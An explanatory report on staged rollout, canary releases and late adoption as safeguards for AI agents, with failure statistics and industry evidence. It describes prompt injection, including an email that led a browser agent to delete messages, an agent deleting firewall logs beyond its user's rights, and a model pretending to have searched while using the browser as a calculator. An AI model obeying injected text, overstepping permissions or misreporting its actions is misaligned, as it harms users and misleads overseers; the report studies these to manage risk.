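# Staged Rollout and Deliberate Late Adoption as Risk Management for Agentic AI

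## What are staged rollout and deliberate late adoption?

Staged rollout means releasing a product to successively larger groups of users and deciding at each step whether to widen, hold or withdraw the release. Deliberate late adoption means that a user or organisation waits before taking up a new product or version, so that other people encounter its faults first. Software companies and their customers have long used these practices, and they now apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as clicking, sending, buying, running code or deleting files. Both practices assume that a fault will come to light while few people have the product, early enough for someone to protect the rest from it.

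### Why an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

A chatbot produces text that a person reads before anything happens. If it drafts a rude reply to a customer, the user can delete the draft, but an agent with access to the mailbox may already have sent it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, makes a similar distinction. Generative AI makes content for people to use, while an agent combines a language model with software tools, outside data, memory and a planning process, and acts without waiting for a human. The agent has whatever privileges somebody has granted it, such as the right to read a calendar, write to a file system or approve a payment.

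Those privileges largely determine how much damage an error can do. The agencies describe an agent that has broad write access to a company's machines so it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even if the insider has no right to delete them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for people who audit AI systems, describes how this can happen without malice, when an agent with deletion access over-interprets an instruction.

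Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents' failures could do more harm than those of other AI systems, because agents can cause harm directly, with no chance for a person to intervene. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired that report, drew the contrast partly in terms of time, saying that a chatbot keeps a human in the loop while an agent can work on a problem for hours or days.

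### Ways to release and ways to wait

In a canary release, a small share of users or traffic gets the new version while the rest stay on the old one, and engineers compare the two. The name comes from the canaries miners carried underground as a warning, because gas overcame the birds first. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* describes the trial as temporary, ending in a decision on whether to proceed. Some companies already release agents this way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a support agent whose new versions start at 1–5% while the team monitors, among other things, the error rate and how often the agent hands a conversation to a human.

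A ring is one tier of users in a staged rollout. For its online services, Microsoft releases a new version first to the development team (ring 0), then to all its employees (ring 1), and then to the first customers (ring 2). Later rings cover progressively larger parts of the service. Between rings, Microsoft lets the new version run for a period it calls bake time. It expects 24 hours, including a period of peak use, to expose most hidden bugs.

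A limited beta opens a product to a restricted group before general release; AI companies often call it a research preview. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the release of a browser agent to 1,000 paying subscribers in August 2025. Anthropic raised the number to 10,000 three weeks later. A new product has no old version to compare it with, so the company relies on its own observations and testers' reports.

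Restricted release looks like staged rollout from the outside but has a different purpose. The provider limits access to selected organisations or vetted users because other people could misuse the model's abilities, and it may never open access to the public. For example, Anthropic currently offers *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its most capable model for cybersecurity and life-sciences research, to organisations that pass its verification programmes.

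Users can delay adoption most precisely with a cooldown, a fixed period before they install a newly published software version. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the software packages a project relies on, now waits until a version has been out for three days, except for security fixes, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Cooldowns predate the current fear of malicious updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) traces them to 2019, when a similar tool called Renovate added a delay because publishers could withdraw a package within 72 hours, breaking projects that had already installed it.

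Tanaka and colleagues also distinguish a cooldown from plain lag, the delay of developers who are inattentive or reluctant to update. The two delays may be equally long, but only a developer using a cooldown has decided what to wait for and which updates should not wait. Late adoption in the wider sense needs no fixed period. A firm that leaves a new browser agent switched off for six months and follows the incident reports is adopting late. An organisation that takes the six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is also partly a late adopter, because it adopts agents early for those tasks but delays using them for everything else.

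The provider decides who may have a version and the user decides whether to take it, but in practice the two decisions overlap. A provider can ship a feature switched off and let users opt in, which Microsoft describes as offloading the decision about risk to them. Dependabot's three-day wait is GitHub's default, and each project can lengthen it, shorten it or turn it off. *Canary Release* (2014) notes that providers cannot fully control when software installed on people's own devices is upgraded. A large customer can also run its own rings. Within the company, Microsoft gives Windows updates first to a small team, then to about 1,000 volunteers, and then more widely.

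Staged rollout gives a provider more power and information than late adoption gives a user. The provider can compare data from the whole early cohort (the users who have the product in the first stages) and halt the release for everyone. A user who waits protects only themselves, learns only what becomes public, and relies on others to go first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* calls those earlier users unpaid beta testers.

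Staging can apply to an agent's permissions as well as its users. The six agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in steps and rolling them back after failures. In an early AI precedent, OpenAI staged the 2019 release of its text generator GPT-2 by model size. It released four versions, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI feared misuse of the larger versions and wanted time to learn from the smaller ones. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but conceded that it could not know of every threat. MIT Technology Review reported that researchers disagreed at the time over whether the policy was a smart precaution or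 a publicity stunt.

### What staging can do

A staged rollout can reveal a failure, limit how many people it affects, and give the developer time to fix it. It can provide any one of these benefits without the others, though people tend to speak of them as one.

Google's engineers give a worked example of limiting. Suppose a defect in a new version makes 20% of its requests fail. If everyone gets the new version at once, the overall failure rate is 20%. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, the overall rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. This protection works even if nobody notices the defect, and it lasts as long as the release stays small. But it also makes the defect harder to see, since an overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise. The 20% stands out only when the engineers count errors separately for each version. They also note that the calculation covers availability but not incidents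 such as data leaks. That omission matters for agents, because a leak of confidential files can be a disaster even if it happens in a small fraction of the traffic.

If an agent misfiles invoices for 1% of customers for a month and nobody notices, the harm is limited, but the developer takes the lack of reported errors as a reason to expand the rollout. A staged rollout can also fail to limit exposure. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by letting people use a copy on its own servers, and planned to publish the model's weights (the file that lets anyone run it) afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. The company could then no longer control who had the model, regardless of what it might have learned from the hosted stage.

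Staged rollout also gives a developer time to work on known weaknesses while few people are exposed to them. Anthropic knew from its own tests, before its browser pilot began, that hidden instructions could make the agent act against its user. The pilot had little to reveal about that weakness, but it let the company work on it with 1,000 people at risk instead of millions.

### From a failure to a response

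A staged rollout stops a failure in time only if five things happen in order. The failure has to occur in the early cohort. Someone has to notice it, trace it to the agent and report it to a person who can act. That person then has to act before the release widens.

On a web service, software can handle nearly all of this. A failed request returns an error code, and a monitor counts the codes for each version. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the old version's, the deployment software can pause the release and perform a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version. This monitoring would miss an agent's mistake that returns no error code, such as sending a well-written email to the wrong person.

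Whether early users encounter a failure depends on what they do. Google's engineers point out that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour will probably miss them. Caution can have a similar effect when testing agents. Anthropic looked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups and advised them to keep the agent off sites involving financial, legal or medical information. That advice was sound for the testers, but it made the pilot less likely to reveal failures that happen on such sites.

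Agent failures are often hard to notice. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), many are only implicit in the final output and become visible in the trajectory, the record of the agent's steps, where a developer may find faulty reasoning, a tool the agent never used or an endless loop. Most users see only the output, such as a finished spreadsheet. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them.

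A user who notices that a folder has vanished may blame herself, a colleague or the mail provider. Developers also have trouble tracing errors to their source. The six agencies describe a group of agents that divide up the approval of a payment and leave fragmented logs, so nobody can easily establish which component caused a mistake. Identical prompts can produce different actions, which makes the problem behind a complaint hard to reproduce. If an attacker misuses a trusted agent, its actions may look legitimate in the logs.

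Then the user needs somewhere to send the report. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends a channel for flagging unexpected behaviour, with developers matching each report to the record of the run. If a user repairs the damage by hand and doesn't report it, developers have nothing to match. A failure's detection probability is the chance that, once it has happened, someone notices, traces and reports it. Each step depends on the one before, so if each succeeded 80% of the time, about half of all failures would reach someone able to respond.

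A staged rollout protects later users only if it is stopped before the update reaches them. Microsoft's cloud division requires a waiting period, or bake time, between stages and generally continues only while no bad signals appear, though it can push an urgent security fix to its whole cloud at once. A rollback also repairs less for an agent than for ordinary software. Returning users to the old version prevents further damage, but it does not restore mail the agent deleted or recall a payment it made.

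### Four kinds of failure

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by source into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Sorting failures by how people discover them is more useful for judging a rollout. Restricted release is the main safeguard against misuse by the agent's own user. Staged rollout and late adoption are meant to catch four other kinds of failure.

Frequent accidents affect a sizeable share of users during ordinary work. For example, an agent might get stuck on a common type of booking form. Even a small cohort soon runs into the problem, and the complaints are similar enough for a developer to see a pattern.

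Rare accidents happen only when the request, data and permissions combine in an unusual way. An agent may over-interpret an instruction and delete too much in only one task out of many thousands, in which case a small cohort may never see it happen. The cohort size needed to observe such an accident can be calculated.

In an attack, somebody deliberately tries to make the agent fail. The characteristic attack on agents is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads turn it against its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to copy a pancake recipe from a web page whose author has written, in white letters on a white background, that any AI reading the page must add a jar of pickles to the user's shopping basket. If the agent treats the hidden line as a command, it adds the pickles. In an Anthropic test, run before the company added new defences, an email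 posing as a request for "mailbox hygiene" led the browser agent to delete the user's messages without asking for confirmation. Bengio and colleagues consider such attacks particularly difficult to defend against because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. They are also difficult to learn about from a small release. Unlike the frequency of accidents, their frequency depends on the attackers as well as on the product and its users, so a first month without incidents may mean only that nobody has tried an attack yet.

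Slow or cumulative harms build up through use that looks satisfactory on any given day. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights a study from the report by Bengio and colleagues on how AI affects people's own skills. The study measured how well clinicians detected tumours three months after AI support was introduced. A one-day bake time could not have detected a change over that period. Risks from permissions can also build up gradually. The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose access the company reviews only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool then gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments.

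That case is both a slow harm and an attack, which makes it especially awkward for anyone relying on a waiting period. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that its default of three days helps against a malicious version that spreads and is caught quickly, but does little against a backdoor that its author has left dormant.

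## How many users does it take to reveal a failure?

Suppose a company gives an email agent to 1,000 users who each ask it to do 20 tasks a week, for a weekly total of 20,000. The agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person once in every 50,000 tasks, on average. The company's chance of learning of the problem in the first week depends on the number of tasks, the failure rate and the probability that a failure is detected.

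### The chance that a failure appears

If p is the chance of failure in one task, a task succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the email agent, p is 1/50,000 and n is 20,000, so the chance of at least one misdirected file during the week is 33%.

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures, which is 0.4 here. A thousand users over ten weeks therefore reveal about as much as 10,000 users in one week. The expected number is easily mistaken for the probability of at least one failure, which is lower. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It produces one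 harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others none.

Even if the email agent misdirects a file, the company may not hear about it. With a detection probability d of 25%, the chance that a task produces a reported failure is dp, or 1 in 200,000. Replacing p with dp, the company has about a 10% chance of receiving a report in the first week. Nine times out of ten it receives none, and if it then releases the agent to 10 million users, the agent will misdirect 4,000 files a week.

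For a 95% chance that the failure happens at least once, the company needs about 3/p tasks, or 150,000. Its 1,000 users would take seven and a half weeks to do that many. For a 95% chance that someone reports the failure, it needs 600,000 tasks, which would take the same users 30 weeks, or 30,000 users one week. Doubling the detection probability would halve the number of tasks needed for a report, and therefore the weeks or users required, without exposing anyone else to the agent.

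### What a clean week rules out

The company doesn't know p, so it has to infer an upper limit from the clean record. A common convention is to consider every failure rate that would have left at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The highest such rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n tasks produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

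After 20,000 clean tasks, the bound is 1 in about 6,700. The true rate of 1 in 50,000 is much lower, but the company can't tell that from these tasks. At 10 million users, a rate of 1 in 6,700 would mean about 30,000 misdirected files a week. The bound also assumes that the company hears of every failure. If users report only a quarter of them, 20,000 tasks without a report provide only as much evidence as 5,000 tasks without a failure. The bound then rises to 1 in about 1,700, or 120,000 failures a week.

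Researchers apply the same rule to agents in the laboratory. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate networks, calls for a few hundred clean runs per test condition before anyone claims that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time. Claiming a rate below 1 in 50,000 would take 150,000 clean runs.

A clean record is harder to interpret when the harm takes several steps. Developers sometimes test whether an agent could complete a dangerous project, such as setting up its own infrastructure, by dividing the project into milestones and starting the agent just before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) calculates what a record with no successes proves about a longer series of attempts. Let p be the chance of passing each of k milestones, and let B be the number of attempts. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is roughly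 Bp^k if each failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

In their example, the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. If failures erase progress, this is enough to conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same conclusion holds for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves half-finished work and resumes it the next day is closer to the second case.

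### Failures before the first report

If each failure has a chance d of leading to a report, it takes 1/d failures on average to get the first report, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. For the email agent, 1/d is four. This average does not depend on the number of users, but a small cohort takes longer to reach four failures.

Cohort size matters after the report, while the company investigates and prepares a rollback. If failures occur at a rate of r per day and the rollback takes T days, the expected total number of failures is about 1/d + rT. The table shows the email agent's figures for a two-day rollback.

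| Users | Failures per week | Average wait for the first report | Average failures up to the first report | Average failures during the two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 10 weeks | 4 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 17 hours | 4 | 11 |
| 10 million | 4,000 | 10 minutes | 4 | 1,100 |

Much of the benefit of staging is therefore in the last column, but the company gets it only if the cohort is still small when the report arrives. If the company expands directly from 1,000 users to 10 million after one week, the failure will usually still be undiscovered and will occur about 1,100 more times during the delay. Adding a week with 10,000 users raises the chance of a report before the next step to about two in three. After a further week with 100,000 users, a report is almost certain.

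These calculations assume that the company acts on a single report. If it waits for three, the average number of failures before it responds rises from four to twelve.

### Changes in a common metric

Engineers can look for frequent problems by comparing the new version with the old one. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's automated system for checking canary releases. The system tests whether the new version is meaningfully worse than a control group. It doesn't check whether either version is healthy in absolute terms, so it can miss a fault that both share. It needs at least five minutes of data, which can include a great many requests on a busy web service.

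The number of users needed in each group is n ≈ 16σ²/Δ², where σ² is the variance of the metric, a measure of how much it differs from user to user, and Δ is the absolute change in the mean that the engineers want to detect. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula with the change written as a percentage of the mean.

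For example, if 10% of users abandon at least one task in a week, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. To detect a rise to 12%, the engineers need 16 × 0.09/0.02², or 3,600 users in each group. To detect a rise to 11%, they need 14,400. Halving the detectable change requires four times as many users because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 1,000 users in each group, the smallest rise they could reliably detect is nearly four percentage points, to about 14%.

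Xia and colleagues report that the smallest relative change Microsoft engineers could expect to detect was about 10% in the earliest ring, 3% for crash rates and similar metrics among outside volunteers, and 0.5% among the general public. By the formula, detecting a 0.5% change takes 400 times as many users as detecting a 10% change. Running a trial longer did little to close that gap. In the earliest ring, extending a trial from seven days to 14 added only about 20% more users, because most of the people in the second week had already appeared in the first.

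This method is of little use for rare failures. Assuming it counted every failure, the company would need about 800,000 tasks in each group to notice that an update had doubled the rate of misdirected files from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 25,000. A group of 1,000 users would take 40 weeks to complete that many tasks.

### When the tasks or the users are not typical

All these calculations treat tasks as independent, but one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. The email agent might make its mistake on every task for the one user in 50,000 who has an unusual mailbox setup. The average rate would still be 1 in 50,000 tasks, and 10 million users would suffer 4,000 failures a week. But the chance that a cohort of 1,000 reveals the failure would fall from the 33% calculated earlier to 2%, because the cohort would have to include such a user. Keeping the same people for another month would not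 raise that chance.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If each user does m tasks and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is ρ, then n tasks give about as much information about the average rate as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks. With 20 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1, the company's 20,000 tasks are equivalent to about 6,900 independent ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses the same problem in laboratory tests by separating the choice of a task from repeated attempts at it. Running one task a thousand times gives a precise success rate for that task but hardly any information about other tasks.

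Earlier steps can also affect later ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a Microsoft system that became less reliable over long conversations, which led the company to limit their length. A cohort that uses an agent in short sessions would miss such a fault, however many sessions it has. Steps can also share a hidden cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a two-step task in which both steps succeed only if the same hidden condition holds. If it holds 1% of the time, the chance of completing both is 1 in 100, whereas multiplying the two steps' probabilities would give 1 in 10,000.

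The early cohort may also use the agent for different things than later users. Perhaps the email agent fails only with payroll files, in 1 in 1,000 payroll tasks. If payroll makes up 2% of all users' tasks, the overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000. But if the volunteers are mostly programmers, for whom payroll makes up 0.2% of tasks, their rate is 1 in 500,000. The chance of seeing the failure in the first week falls from 33% to 4%.

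Usage data confirm that early users of AI products are unusual. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which used OpenAI's data on its coding agent Codex, found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used the agent in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations. These individuals were unusually intensive users. A small cohort of such people can reveal more than its size suggests, because people who give an agent 100 tasks a week reach a rare failure five times as fast as people who give it 20. But their tasks may not represent those of later adopters. Among American public companies, the earliest adopters of ChatGPT's enterprise version were larger and more highly valued than average, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026).

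No single correction works for every product. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) studied a shopping platform where 6.1% of users had adopted the AI assistant. These adopters spent more than twice as long logged in as other users, as one would expect, but adoption was higher among older people and women, the reverse of the usual pattern for general-purpose AI tools. A company can give more weight to groups that are scarce in its cohort, but not to a group that is missing from it.

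Volunteers' comments can be misleading. Xia and colleagues describe a trial in which Microsoft changed the default view in its Word app for Android to make editing easier. Most of the volunteers who commented liked the change, but engagement rose only among the roughly 30% of the group who edited or created documents, and fell among those who only read them. Users also switched away from the default view 13% more often within five seconds of opening a document. Microsoft redesigned the feature.

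Choosing the cohort at random from all users would remove this bias. But Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it would also expose ordinary customers, who never asked to be testers, to the untested version, and that developers would get fewer detailed comments. This is a serious objection when the agent has access to people's accounts.

Some harms, such as the gradual loss of a skill, appear only after long use, and adding more users does not make them appear sooner. If the effect shows only after three months, only people who have used the agent that long count towards n. In a product whose user base doubles every month, they are at most one-eighth of current users, so most people are exposed before the evidence arrives. The same problem arises in medicine when a drug's harms emerge after a trial has ended, and some doctors do not report them.

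With attacks, the failure rate is the chance that a task meets an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. If nobody planted hidden instructions during the first week, 20,000 tasks without a failure provide no information about how often attacks succeed. Suppose half of all attacks would succeed, and a criminal then plants instructions that the agent will read in one task out of 10,000. The failure rate rises from zero to 1 in 20,000, which is 10,000 failures a week among 10 million users. The criminal also chooses when to start and whom to target, so no fixed p can describe future failures. A company can measure how often attacks succeed by paying people to attack the agent.

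### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Since small cohorts miss rare failures, researchers have tried to get more information from each test. A model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a query will produce an unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and found that 1.6% produced a harmful answer when they took only the model's most likely answer to each, but 74% did so at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

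Jones and colleagues rank the test queries by this probability, q, and convert it to a score, −log(−log q). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. The researchers fit a line through the ten riskiest queries and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

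They tested the method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

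The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so forecasts that fell outside the factor-of-ten band were often far outside it. The researchers also assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries. The method therefore corrects for the small size of a beta test, but not for unrepresentative volunteers or attackers who adapt.

A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), found a weakness in the method even without such changes. They applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried. A forecast can be too low when a small sample contains none of the most dangerous kind of input, because extrapolating from ordinary prompts can't predict what the missing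 kind will do. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a larger set of 891, standing in for real use, usually contained at least one.

To fix this, they retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 (a game in which the model must keep a password secret) and a factor of 14 (a grid with traps). On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the approach is unproven for the large models behind commercial agents.

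Other methods make rare failures happen more often during testing and then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more readily, then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition and can estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift computing power towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that an existing estimation method tends to overestimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, a range where plain repetition is impractical.

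These estimates apply to particular queries, and small changes in wording can change them greatly. In one case from Angell and colleagues, a paraphrase raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial agent do not have. They tested it only on single exchanges, while an agent's task may involve hundreds of steps.

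OpenAI's approach is closer to a staged rollout without users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. For types of disallowed content whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. With other misbehaviour included, such as deceiving the user about tools, the replay was right 84% of the time. Across all 20 types, however, its estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. Its worst error was in estimating how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The replay predicted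 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

The same team calculated how rare a new problem could be before their audit might miss it. They examined about 700,000 samples of real traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. Under the rule of three, a problem absent from that many samples should be rarer than 1 in 230,000. But the researchers assumed that the audit would recognise a new type of misbehaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such types. Under these assumptions, the audit could rule out only problems more common than about 1 in 35,000. The email agent's failure, at 1 in 50,000, would be too rare for the audit to rule out.

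Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and accounts that have since changed. Letting the unreleased agent act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the agent's tools, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

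Even a perfect replay of old conversations can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also contain few requests that would test an ability that earlier models lacked.

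## What does the record of software releases show?

Tests and replays miss some failures, so software companies also try new versions on a small share of live traffic (a canary release). Most published results come from companies describing their own systems. These results are good evidence that canary releases catch crashes, failed requests and slowdowns, but much weaker evidence of how much harm this prevents.

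### A canary release step by step

Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes to the company's live systems every day. Davidovič and Beyer write that a separate program, the rollout tool, first installs the change on a small part of a service. This trial, called a canary, must cover enough of the service and run long enough to represent the whole. Google's engineers add that the trial needs more traffic when requests are more varied. A team that releases 20 times a day cannot run week-long trials, and the engineers advise against running two canaries at once because their effects could mix.

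The rollout tool then sends the service a list of the canary and control machines and the period to compare. Without a control group, engineers would have to compare the new version with the old one's earlier performance. If they released on a Monday, they might mistake the difference between a weekend and a working day for an effect of the release.

Machines that have been running the old version for days are an imperfect control, because a newly started program behaves differently. For example, its cache, a store of recently used data, is still empty. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, recommend starting fresh copies of the old version at the same time as the canary, in the same number and with the same kind of traffic. They also suggest occasionally running the same version in both groups to test the analysis, which is faulty if it finds a difference.

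The service next compares guardrail metrics, such as the crash rate and the share of failed requests. Google's engineers suggest using at most about a dozen, chosen because they reflect problems users would notice. Processor use is a poor choice for many services because it can rise without affecting anyone, and engineers start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

Each comparison needs a statistical test to separate real differences from chance. Dauginis and Chen describe the canary system at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. The system uses Fisher's exact test for metrics such as the share of failed requests. Suppose the canary and the control each handle 100 requests, and six fail, all in the canary. If the two versions were equally reliable, chance would put all six failures in the canary only 1.4% of the time,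 so the new version is probably at fault.

Google's service for evaluating canaries, which are trial releases to a small part of a system, fails a canary if any single check fails. It returns a pass, a fail or, if it cannot get the data, no verdict. It deliberately gives no confidence score, so that each team's rollout tool does not need its own rule for interpreting one. Based on the result, the tool widens the release, rolls it back or alerts an engineer. Google's engineers recommend checking for obvious trouble, such as crashes, in a small first stage and leaving subtler metrics to a larger second stage.

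People can still defeat the system. Some metrics fluctuate in normal operation, so the service learns from past releases which checks usually fail and ignores them. An engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can therefore train the service to accept it. Davidovič and Beyer also report incidents in which engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version, often because they distrusted the automation.

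### Hundreds of rollouts at Microsoft Office

The most detailed published results come from Xia and colleagues, who examined the logs of hundreds of Office rollouts over several months in 2018. Microsoft released each change through four rings. Within each ring, engineers randomly assigned some users to the new version and kept the others on the old one. The researchers call this a controlled rollout. In an ordinary phased rollout, everyone in the ring gets the new version.

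| Ring | Users | Duration | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and employees who volunteer) | From under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | People are using the feature; no serious bug or crash moves a guardrail metric by more than about 10% |
| Internal (employees who regularly use the product) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | The same 10% limit; no harm to product use |
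| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Metrics for the feature itself improve; no harm to guardrail metrics or to long-term measures such as retention |
| Production (the general public) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The feature improves its own metrics or the long-term ones; engineers may have to weigh gains against losses |

Before looking at these metrics, the engineers check that the ratio of users in the two groups matches the plan. If they planned an even split but far fewer users appear in the new version's group, some data may be missing, perhaps because the new version is failing before it can send any. Such a mismatch usually invalidates the comparison.

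In the two inner rings, 35% of rollouts showed a statistically significant change in guardrail metrics. Of those, 79% showed it within three days and the rest within seven. Most changes were between 10% and 50%. The researchers estimated that waiting 14 days would have revealed a change in only another 3% of rollouts, so they recommend waiting seven days. But they assumed that the size of the effect would stay the same in the second week, so the estimate excludes any harm that takes two weeks to develop.

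In the two outer rings, guardrail metrics changed significantly in about 30% of rollouts, and long-term or feature-specific metrics did in 61%. Most of these changes were smaller than the roughly 10% that the inner rings can detect, so passing the inner rings is only weak evidence against, say, a 5% rise in crashes.

Xia and colleagues say that ordinary phased rollout reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more, because engineers have to compare metrics from before and after the release. They give the example of the Word trial described earlier, in which a measure of user engagement was about 2.5% higher with the new view. The difference was clear when the two groups ran side by side, but normal daily variation hid it when the researchers plotted a week of one version followed by a week of the other. The 10% figure is an informed judgement, because they did not test the two methods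 against each other across the hundreds of rollouts.

All the researchers worked, or had worked, for the Microsoft team that provides the company's experimentation platform, so they had unusually good access to the data and a reason to present the method favourably. Their results don't show how many of the movements were harmful, since a guardrail metric can also improve. Some were probably false alarms. The researchers used a strict threshold, which a harmless rollout would cross only 1% of the time on any one metric. But if engineers check 30 independent metrics, about 26% of harmless rollouts will cross it on at least one.

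A change in a metric also doesn't show how much harm the inner rings prevented. Microsoft would need to know what would have happened without them. If crashes rise by 15% among 300 employees, for example, engineers might have found the fault a week later among outside volunteers anyway, or it might have affected only a rarely used feature.

### How many incidents do canaries prevent?

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases "can prevent a quarter of all incidents" on its services, including most of those that affect users. The original source is a Google Cloud blog post by Davidovich, who worked at Waze, and Chamley, who worked at Google Cloud. The post promotes Spinnaker, a release tool that Google built with Netflix.

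The post doesn't give the number of incidents, the period or the method. Waze may have reviewed past incidents and judged which ones a canary would have caught, but that is a guess. Waze was still testing the release process shown in the post, and a person had to confirm the result of each canary. The figure is best read as an experienced team's opinion about what canaries could do.

Google's own team found it very hard to measure the benefit of its service. The engineers first tried to estimate it from records of past changes, but teams released software in too many different ways. They also considered an experiment in which the service would ignore some failed canaries to see how much damage followed, but decided against it because the severity of an outage depends on so many other things that the results would not have been clear.

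The service's developers settled on what they call near-miss analysis. They looked through reports of major outages for outages the service could have prevented but did not. If a new feature would have prevented an outage that cost $10 million, they credited the feature with $10 million once they had built it. This method is useful for deciding what to build next, but it assumes that a similar outage would happen again.

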